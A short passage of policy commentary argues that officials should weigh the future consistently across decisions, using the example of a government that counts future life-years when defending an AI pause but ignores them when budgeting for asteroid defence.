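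Officials can at least give the future the same weight in every decision. If a government values the future at 24,000 life-years per living person when it defends an AI pause, but at nothing when it sets the budget for asteroid defence, it is probably choosing the weight to fit a decision it has already made.
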